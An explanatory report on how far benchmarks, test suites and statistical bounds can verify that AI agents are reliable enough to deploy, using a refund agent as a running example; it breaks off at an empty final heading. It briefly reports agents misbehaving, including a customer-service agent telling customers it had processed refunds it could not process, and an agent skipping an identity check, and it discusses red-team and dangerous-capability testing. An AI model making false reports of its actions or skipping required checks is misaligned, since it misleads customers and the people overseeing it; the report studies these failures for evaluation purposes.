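# Whether existing evaluation methods can verify that AI agents are reliable enough to deploy

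## What it takes to verify that an agent is reliable

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and acts through tools such as databases, browsers or code. Unlike a chatbot that only explains a refund policy, an agent can look up the order, check it against the policy and send the money. To decide whether an agent is good enough for real work, companies mostly rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), test suites that a team runs on its own agent at every change, and people who read the agent's work. They then add guardrails, which are controls outside the model that block or limit its actions while it runs, to catch what the testing missed. Whether these measures can verify that an agent is reliable depends on the exact claim and what it is about.

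An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, which gives the model tools, instructions, memory and limits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness affects the results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives the reliability of rankings of complete systems as 0.94 to 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For rankings of models alone, reliability is between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would add at most about 0.10. So if a buyer picks a model from a leaderboard and puts it into a different harness, the leaderboard score does not cover the resulting system.

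*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) treats a deployment as a particular model version in a particular harness, with its tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, at a particular time. The same product poses a very different risk when it has credentials to change live accounts than when it has read-only access in a sealed test environment.

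### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do, and people usually report it as an average success rate on a set of tasks. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period under stated operating conditions. This definition comes from software and systems engineering and is much older than language models. For an agent, the operating conditions are the users, requests, tools and permissions that the reliability claim covers.

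A customer-service agent might handle 10,000 refund requests a month. Its owner requires that at most 1 request in 20 end in a wrong refund amount, an error the company can reverse, and that at most 1 in 10,000 expose another customer's data. At those limits, the agent would get 500 refunds wrong and expose one customer's data every month.

Suppose an agent gets 96% of the refund tasks in a benchmark right. It appears to meet the limit on wrong amounts, since 4% is less than 1 in 20. But the score doesn't show whether it meets the limit on data exposure, because an average counts a refund that is two dollars short and a leaked home address as one failure each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes permanently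 deletes documents. The average also doesn't show whether the failures were predictable. If the refund agent always fails on the same kind of request, such as orders paid with two cards, its owner can send those requests to a clerk, but if it fails on a different 4% every time, the owner can't tell which ones to send.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from error-free, though they grant that an agent that never erred would be reliable anyway. For strict requirements, separate measurement should remain necessary even as models get much better. An agent that gets 99.9% of requests right is excellent by ordinary standards, but it would still fail ten times a month in this example, and the owner would still need to know whether more than one of those failures is a data exposure.

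### The three parts of a reliability claim

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the older discipline of reliability engineering to AI. It holds that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. These three requirements are the corners of its "reliability triangle".

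Failure is hard to define. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has already volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, and no harm was done. The call was a success if failure means exposing someone's data, but if failure includes breaking the procedure, it was a failure and a useful warning, since a stranger who guessed a reference would also have got through. Pan and colleagues would count the skipped check as a failure, because their definition covers unauthorised actions and policy violations as well as wrong results. They also count it as reliable behaviour when an agent detects that it cannot support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That seems right, but the owner of the refund agent then has to cap how often this may happen, because otherwise an agent that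 handed over every request would count as perfectly reliable.

The operating conditions specify which requests the claim covers: which languages and products, how large a refund, which records the agent may read. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet specify these conditions for agents in general. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution of requests for computing a failure rate, and the software around the agent keeps changing. They are probably right about general-purpose assistants. A refund desk handles a much narrower range of requests, and its owner can read last month's 10,000 to see what they involve.

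Evidence that an agent is reliable consists of tests before release and records from use afterwards. The records have to include exposure (the number of requests, tasks or hours in which a failure could have occurred), because a failure rate is failures divided by exposure. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's rate per thousand miles was about a seventh of Zoox's (0.083 against 0.593). When a team changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a policy, the earlier evidence no longer covers the parts of the agent that the change affects, so the team has to retest those parts.

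A complete claim about the refund agent might be that at most 1 request in 10,000 will expose another customer's data over the next month. The claim would apply only to requests in English about orders under $200, with the agent's current model, harness and permissions, and would include the number of test requests and live requests it is based on. Few published claims about agents come close to this level of detail.

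### Three positions on the existing methods

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how far existing methods support such a claim. One view is that they suffice for any claim that evaluators can state and do the arithmetic for in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this case formally for safety tests of models, but the argument is general. Given a failure rate, a number of trials and a standard of evidence, evaluators can use a short formula to work out which claims a test can support before they run it. Tests of ordinary size are adequate for frequent failures but orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. The formula covers only the first of Kaur's three conditions for moving from test to deployment: there must be enough trials, the test inputs must resemble the real ones, and a pass must reflect something more general than success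 on those particular inputs.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) turns the same idea into a procedure. Experts grade an agent's answers in a pilot, and the grades determine a rule for which answers may go out without review. Beforehand, the organisation sets the largest share of errors it will tolerate among the released answers and the probability it will accept of the chosen rule exceeding that limit. The refund agent's limit of 1 wrong amount in 20 is almost the same kind of limit.

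The best example from practice is Fin's *Why not just ship it*, which describes how the makers of a customer-service agent release changes to it. They replay a few thousand real conversations through the old and new versions with identical inputs. Staff read a sample, and model judges (language models that score an agent's work) grade every conversation. If the new version looks good, the team randomly assigns it part of the live traffic and compares the results. In 2024 a judge flagged a version that told customers it had processed their refunds when it had no way to do so. Fin blocked the release and spent about two months fixing it. Since early 2023, the share of conversations that the agent resolves has risen from about 30% to 76%.

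Other builders make similar arguments, with varying confidence. Anthropic outlines a test for a refund agent that checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and left a processed refund in the system. Sierra, another maker of customer-service agents, makes the strongest claim. Its *Simulations* says that simulated conversations "ensure reliability at scale", but later promises only that an agent will handle "all known cases well". OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that tests built for a firm's own workflow can help decide when a system is ready to launch, while general benchmarks cannot reveal everything about how it will perform there. All of these companies sell agents or the models behind them, so their claims warrant some skepticism.

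Fin's record is good evidence that this kind of testing improves an agent and stops bad releases. It is weaker evidence that a failure rate is below some limit, because a comparison of two versions shows which is better, but both could be over the limit. The resolution rate can miss failures too, because Fin also counts a conversation as resolved when no human was needed afterwards, and a customer who received $20 too much has little reason to ask for one.

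Rabanser and colleagues argue that current evaluations measure capability and leave reliability largely unmeasured. The typical benchmark reports one average from a single run in a fixed environment. They give the example of an agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. A single run would record only one of those outcomes. They propose also measuring, among other things, whether an agent acts the same way when given the same request again, whether it can handle a reworded request and whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. They found that two years of new models brought only small gains on such measures, while accuracy rose quickly.

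This criticism applies fully to public benchmarks. It applies less to a team like Fin's, which replays its own traffic and keeps watching live conversations. The proposed measures also would not give the owner of the refund agent a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer the measures as a "working operationalization" that can be computed today while the field works out failure definitions and operating conditions.

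The remaining position is that reliability belongs to the whole system, including its limits and the people who check it, so testing the agent alone cannot show that it is reliable. In the strong form held by Hsu and colleagues, an agent's reliability depends on how much it does on its own, where it operates, what it may do and what contains it. Each part of such a claim can then be tested separately. A claim that people approve the agent's actions fails if the logs show them approving by reflex, and a claim about a control fails if the control is documented but missing from the running system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and a good deal of practitioner material, reaches the compatible conclusion that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

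Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put numbers on this. They ran 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether kidney injury followed a CT scan, and states how confident it is. A rule then decides which answers go to a clinician. Two of the agents were practically tied when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5% correct. To qualify at a target of 76% with clinicians' help, one needed review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. What separates two such agents is how easily someone can pick out the wrong answers and send them to a person. (A target of 76% is low for clinical work, so the study is better evidence for the method than for the agents.)

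Testing an agent alone can mislead, as the refund agent shows. If it requests the wrong customer's record once in 1,000 requests and would pass on what it finds, then tested alone it exceeds the limit on data exposure by a factor of ten. But it could be deployed with a database permission that returns only the records of the customer in the conversation. If that permission works, the mistaken requests won't return another customer's record, and the deployment may well meet a requirement that the agent alone fails.

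Testing still matters. Chatrath and colleagues qualify their systems statistically on held-out cases, an approach close to Kaur's, but they test the agent together with the rule for human review. The disagreement is therefore only about whether anyone can test a whole system at the failure rates that matter, and whether the results still hold in use.

### Consequences and human checks

The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it has to be. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, where certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and allows milder failures to be more frequent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that release criteria for agents depend on their autonomy, the sensitivity of the domain and the scope of what they can do. The refund agent's limit on data exposure is 500 times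 as strict as its limit on wrong refunds because the company can correct a wrong refund but cannot take back an address that a stranger has read. The stricter limit also takes more evidence to verify. If an agent were at both limits, a replay of 3,000 past conversations would turn up plenty of wrong refunds but most likely no data exposure. For Hsu and colleagues, a failed safety minimum blocks the claim however good the average is.

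It also matters whether a person checks the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist someone from agents that act unattended. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion, so it wastes only a little time. When an unattended agent errs, nobody can stop the error before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Hsu and colleagues describe five tiers between these cases, from agents that only read and suggest, through agents that pause for approval before every material action, to agents that act within fixed limits and notify a person afterwards. Pan and colleagues advise starting with tasks where a person confirms the result, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use. *Measuring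 Agents in Production*, by a separate group (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), surveyed builders in 2025 and found that many were already keeping people in the loop.

If a human clerk approves every refund, the owner has to verify how often wrong amounts get past the clerk, so evidence about the clerk becomes as important as evidence about the agent. An agent that proposes a wrong amount one time in ten would meet the limit of 1 in 20 as long as the clerk catches at least half of those errors. But this check covers only what the clerk reviews, so an agent that writes to customers directly can still put someone else's address in a message.

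## How many test runs a reliability claim needs

The owner of the refund agent can test it alone or together with the clerk and the database permission. Either way, the owner runs it on requests and counts the failures. The number of requests needed depends mostly on how low the limit is.

### The zero-failure bound

If an agent fails each request independently with probability p, it completes n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets 1 refund in 20 wrong would handle 10 requests without an error about 60% of the time, so 10 clean runs are very weak evidence against that error rate. It would handle 59 without an error slightly less than 5% of the time. An owner who has seen 59 clean runs can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the agent gets fewer than 1 refund in 20 wrong. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent with an error rate of 1 in 20 or higher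 would pass the 59-run test less than 5% of the time.

For any other limit p, the number of runs n is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after n clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The exact formula gives 59 runs for a limit of 1 in 20, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

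The refund agent's limit on wrong amounts is easy to test. Testing its limit on exposing customers' data takes about 30,000 requests, or three months of traffic, without a single exposure. Even then, the result only supports a claim about the risk per request. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one exposure in a month of 10,000 requests is 63%.

Some published rules require far fewer runs. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes a way of building agents from written specifications, recommends running each high-risk test, such as those on handling personal data, 50 times and allowing no failures. After 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, nearly 600 times the refund agent's limit on exposures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines rules that let an agent act alone after a run of approved actions, and calculates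 that after ten clean approvals the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. Under such rules, a person also approves every action that counts towards the total. If that person was rejecting the bad ones, the clean record is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent, which will now act without review.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, the test requests come in the same mix as real ones, and the system stays the same between test and use. A new model version breaks the last condition. Many test sets don't match the real mix because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, teams often start from test cases they already have. Independence is easy to misjudge, and it fails when a team runs the same tasks repeatedly, which is a very common test design.

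### When the test turns up failures

Most agents will fail at least once in a long test. The owner can still verify that the failure rate is below a limit p, but needs more runs than if the agent had never failed. An agent with a failure rate of exactly p has a probability of (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) of failing at most once in n runs, and each further failure observed adds another term. The owner needs enough runs to bring that sum down to 5%.

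| Failures in the test | Runs for 1 in 20 | Runs for 1 in 1,000 | Runs for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 153 | about 7,750 | about 77,500 |

A test needs fewer runs if it accepts a lower level of confidence. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same exact method to control software trained by trial and error. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 20 takes 45 runs if none fail and 132 if three do.

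Before testing starts, the owner has to set the number of runs and the number of failures allowed. Suppose the plan is to run 59 requests and, if one fails, to continue to 93. An agent exactly at the limit then gets two chances to pass, and passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the team repairs the agent after a failure, the count starts again.

The agent that appeared to meet the limit on wrong amounts got 96% of its benchmark tasks right. If the benchmark had 100 tasks, those 4 failures are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 9%. An agent that keeps failing 4% of the time would need roughly 1,350 runs before its owner could claim a failure rate below 5%.

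Good agents can also fail short tests. An agent that gets 1 refund in 100 wrong, a fifth of the allowed error rate, still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 runs. For this reason, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* chooses the number of runs to limit both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. For data exposure, an agent whose true rate is half the limit would need about 194,000 runs, with up to 12 exposures allowed, to have an 80% chance of passing.

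*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the test result. The software runs an agent several times on a scenario and computes a 95% confidence interval for its pass rate, which is the range of rates reasonably compatible with the results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". In one worked example, an agent that has to pass at least 85% of the time passes 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. With the same 90% pass rate, the result would still be inconclusive after 100 runs, but after 200 the lower end of the interval would reach 85.3% and the agent would pass.

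Most test suites would have marked 45 out of 50 as a pass, so the third verdict is an improvement, but it is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, one full check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

A sequential test reduces the number of runs needed by checking the evidence after every run and stopping when it is strong enough. In a calculated example with a required pass rate of 90%, a fixed test needs about 109 runs, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent meets that rate and 34 if its rate has dropped to 80%. Because the stopping rule accounts for repeated checks, it also avoids the problem of an owner who keeps testing after a failure. But a sequential test saves few runs when the owner wants to show that a failure such as an exposure is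 rare. One exposure can end the test early, but each clean run adds so little evidence that a good result still takes tens of thousands of runs.

### Many runs of the same few tasks

A team with only 100 tasks may reach 1,000 runs by running each task 10 times, but these are not 1,000 independent tests. Suppose the refund agent mixes up records whenever two customers share a name and a postcode. If none of the 100 tasks involves such a pair, no number of repeat runs will reveal the problem.

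Repeated runs of a task add less information when their results are more similar. This similarity is usually measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies this measure to agents. At a correlation of 0, repeating a task is as informative as running a new one, and at 1 it adds nothing. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

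Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation was 0.744. At that value, 100 tasks with 10 runs each are worth about 130 independent runs, and no amount of repetition would get them past 134. If all 1,000 runs were clean, the bound on the failure rate would be somewhere around 2.3%, when the rule of three would have given 0.3%. (As Kaur notes, putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation, but the more careful methods move the bound in the same direction.)

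These models wrote one program per run. An agent that takes many steps may vary more from run to run, which would make repeated runs more useful. A team can check this by running each of its own tasks two or three times, which Zhou and colleagues consider enough to estimate the correlation. They would use the rest of the budget for new tasks, because on their benchmark even unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%.

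Repeated runs also add little information when models rate items instead of solving problems. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

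Published results sometimes leave out the information needed to correct for this. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a problem on 4 of 328 prompts after the model had answered each prompt five times. Readers can work out the share of prompts with a problem but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

Whether repeats help also depends on what the team wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeats can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the team needs. But a deployment decision depends on accuracy across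 the wider population, and repeats cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 in the benchmark. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not show which was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard.

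The NIST guidance recommends a type of statistical model that estimates both how hard each question is and how able each system is. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gives narrower intervals than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the guidance, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, results differed a lot from question to question but were fairly stable when the same question was repeated. On questions about logical fallacies, results varied less between questions and more between repeats, so repeats would be more useful there. These methods improve the estimate of average performance but cannot reveal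 a kind of failure that none of the questions triggers.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that asks a system each question several times, for example ten, and takes the most frequent answer. The method correctly computes the 95% lower limit on reliability from the number of questions with known answers, not the total number of runs. For the five models tested, that limit was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the estimate. Margins of this size are fine for choosing between models but far too wide for verifying a requirement like a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

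### Very low failure rates

Engineers ran into these limits with aircraft software decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the same formula, (1 − p)^n, and considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

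Fixing bugs found during testing doesn't help enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the flight requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. The paper explains that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

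The refund agent's requirement is far less strict. One exposure a month is about one in 720 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as "low reliability". They also show that testing is much easier for a system that receives inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing even the one-in-a-billion requirement would take only 1.3 years. They didn't think this would help with aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second, but it does help with a refund desk, where a company can run thousands of test requests in parallel.

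Those runs can be cheap as well. Bhardwaj paid $227 for 7,605 runs of fairly simple agents, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost about $900. Finding 30,000 sufficiently different requests and checking every result would cost more. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar observation in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), when they returned to their argument almost twenty years later. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now about the test environment and the method of deciding whether an output is correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no software could be verified. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that someone can feasibly collect.

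For the refund agent, a checker that misses half of all exposures would double the number of runs needed. If it finds none in 30,000 runs, the true rate could still be 2 in 10,000.

### What earlier evidence can add

An agent's owner usually has some evidence of its reliability before testing, such as a previous version's good record or the team's experience building similar agents. In Bayesian statistics, the owner can use this evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update these probabilities, called the prior, with the test results.

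Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After t hours without a failure, that observer should give the system a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without one. Supporting a claim that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours would therefore take a billion failure-free hours. Similarly, for separate requests, if every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next request fails after n successes is 1/(n + 2), so *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives a 1 in 12 chance of failure after ten clean runs.

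A stronger prior reduces the number of test runs needed. If the prior is a beta distribution with its first parameter set to 1, it has exactly the same effect as a certain number of clean runs already observed. A prior equivalent to 20,000 clean runs would reduce the test for data exposure from about 30,000 runs to about 10,000. The owner would then have to justify the 20,000. A previous version that handled 20,000 live requests without an exposure could justify some of them, but only to the extent that the new version would fail in the same situations and no others.

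A good record in building such systems is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, without other knowledge, the chance of success in the next project after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful projects, there is still a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth falls short. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their view the gain is not dramatic. In another of their examples, someone who wants to claim a median of a million hours to failure, but is willing to test for only a thousand, would have to believe the claim more or less fully before the test began.

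This seems right for very strict requirements. Priors can be more useful for an ordinary update to an agent, because the team has plenty of data on the old version and a more modest question to answer. Bhardwaj includes a Bayesian option that takes the old pass rate into account and computes the probability that the new version is worse by more than a set margin.

### How much a clean benchmark is worth

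To measure how far a clean result should move someone's opinion, Kaur takes two possible failure rates, one half the other, and divides the chance of a clean result under the lower rate by the chance under the higher one. If this ratio is close to 1, the result should barely change the reader's opinion, whatever it was before.

The main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask a model for harmful output. Suppose a model answers all 520 safely. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model fails 1 time in 200 as if it fails 1 time in 100, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, and 1.03 times as likely at 1 in 20,000 as at 1 in 10,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would answer all 520 safely 59% of the time.

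Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but readers can check these figures with a calculator (0.999^520 is 0.594). By the zero-failure bound, an AdvBench run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. The bound assumes that the 520 prompts are independent, and many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template.

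With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a failure rate of 1.33 in 1,000. At lower rates a single failure is stronger evidence, about 26 times as strong at around 1 in 10,000. At higher rates the clean result is stronger. At 1 in 100, even a result with one failure favours the lower of the two rates being compared, because a model that failed 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times.

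How strong the evidence has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing a bad system is 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, and the owner initially considers the two rates equally likely, a test with no failures has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100. The lowest failure rate a team can test for depends on how many independent runs it can do. A company with 10,000 requests a month could test the refund agent's limit on exposures, but a standard benchmark is too small to do so.

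Comparing two versions takes more data than checking one against a limit. If an agent completes 299 prompts without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a failure rate of 1 in 100, the team needs about 3,679 prompts for each version.

### Failures that take several steps

Some failures happen only if several things go wrong in a row. The refund agent might open the wrong customer's record, fail to notice, and then copy that customer's address into a message. Testing each step separately looks like a way to verify a very low failure rate with few runs, since the probabilities of the individual errors multiply.

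*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is valid for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where the agent's success is the bad outcome. Its example comes from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who divided a task into four stages and ran two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times each from a prepared starting point at every stage. Each model failed all 40 of its runs.

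Ten failures in ten attempts at one stage of a task are weak evidence that an agent can't complete the task. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, the combined results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task in one go is at most about 6 in 100,000. Showing the same thing by testing the whole task from the start would take about 61,000 runs, all of them failures.

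In use, however, an agent may try many times, and the risk then depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, the 40 runs are enough to show that its chance of finishing is at most 1 in 100 over up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If it keeps its progress, the same runs are enough to show this for only up to 10 attempts. The refund agent's risk would depend on whether a wrongly opened record stays in the conversation after the agent has avoided leaking it once.

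Both figures rest on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to get through a stage in real use than from the prepared position, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, and it can be false when the same cause gets the agent through more than one stage. Suppose an agent gets through both stages of a two-stage task whenever it misreads an instruction in a particular way, which happens 1 time in 100, and otherwise gets through neither. Multiplying the two stages' rates of 1 in 100 gives 1 in 10,000, but the true rate for the whole task is 1 in 100. Agents seem quite likely to have such shared causes, because the same model with the same instructions takes every step. Testing by stages is a good way to find the weak stage, but the very low rates it produces need support from runs of the whole task.

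### Stress tests

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. They can try difficult cases, such as customers with identical names, interrupted tool calls or contradictory instructions, and may find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary traffic would produce once a year.

Kaur supports part of this reply. The value of a test depends on how differently good and bad systems do on it. Suppose a skilled tester's campaign finds a problem in 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. A campaign that finds nothing is then as much evidence of reliability as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are made up for illustration. To get real ones, testers would have to try their campaign on systems already known to be bad and others known to be acceptable. Even a campaign of a hundred attempts counts as one trial,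 because the tester chooses each attempt based on the result of the last.

To estimate a failure rate in real use from stress tests, the owner also has to know how often the difficult conditions occur. Suppose the agent exposes data in 2% of test requests that involve two customers with the same name. If such requests make up 1 in 1,000 of real traffic, they add 1 exposure per 50,000 requests, well within the limit. If they make up 1 in 100, they add 1 per 5,000, which is twice the limit, so this group alone is enough for the agent to fail. The owner can estimate these shares from past requests, but the calculation covers only the groups that someone thought to test.

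Engineers can often avoid running so many tests on a mechanical part by testing it under a heavier load. If a bracket holds twice its normal load, it will very probably hold the normal load too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale from easy to hard, because it fails on particular combinations of events. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. An agent that copes with an angry customer writing in three languages may still send the wrong refund on a plain request paid with two cards.

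## Benchmarks and the step from a test score to real work

A count of failures supports a claim about real use only if each run was judged correctly and the test requests resemble the ones the agent will get. Public benchmarks often violate one or both of these conditions.

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, is a good example of how a score comes about. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe the original version, which has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a second language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database, and the harness passes messages between the two models until the conversation ends. A program then checks whether the database matches the one final state that the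 benchmark's builders recorded as correct, and whether the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass, and its score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning from a benchmark score to deployment into three inferences: that the score reflects what the agent can do, that this ability carries over to real work, and that the agent won't cause serious harm while doing that work. A pass rate can't confirm any of these by itself, so the paper recommends also reading the logs, which record what the agent received, did and produced.

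### Errors in tasks and grading

A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser's team therefore used only the other 26, and agents were considerably more accurate on these than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because a wrong key makes an agent that confidently solves a task look overconfident. Kirgis and colleagues studied logs from the same airline tasks and concluded that errors and ambiguities had caused scores to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed on all five attempts at a task.

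Other benchmarks have similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, which found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's maintainers later did their own manual review and revised the benchmark, but changed only 21 of those 68 tasks. Careful builders can catch many such errors before release. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that a manual review of all 580 of its customer-service tasks found 101 that needed correcting.

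Even when the task is sound, the grader can misjudge what the agent did. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review the full records of 496 runs on four benchmarks for tool-using agents. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. Some agents had reached the goal by a route that the checker didn't accept, and others had passed with the work unfinished. Benchmarks graded by a language model were also unstable: 23 evaluations of the same setup on one of them gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. (The paper introduces a competing benchmark, so its authors had a reason to look hard for faults.)

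Grading errors of this size matter a lot for a reliability claim. If a grader rejects 5% of correct refunds, even a perfect agent appears to fail 1 time in 20, and no number of runs will show that it meets the limit on wrong amounts. Accepting bad refunds is more dangerous. A grader that misses a third of them makes a 6% error rate look like 4%. Adding tasks doesn't reduce either bias. The owner must have people check a sample of the passes and a sample of the failures, estimate both kinds of grading error, and correct the measured error rate.

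### Scoring without doing the tasks

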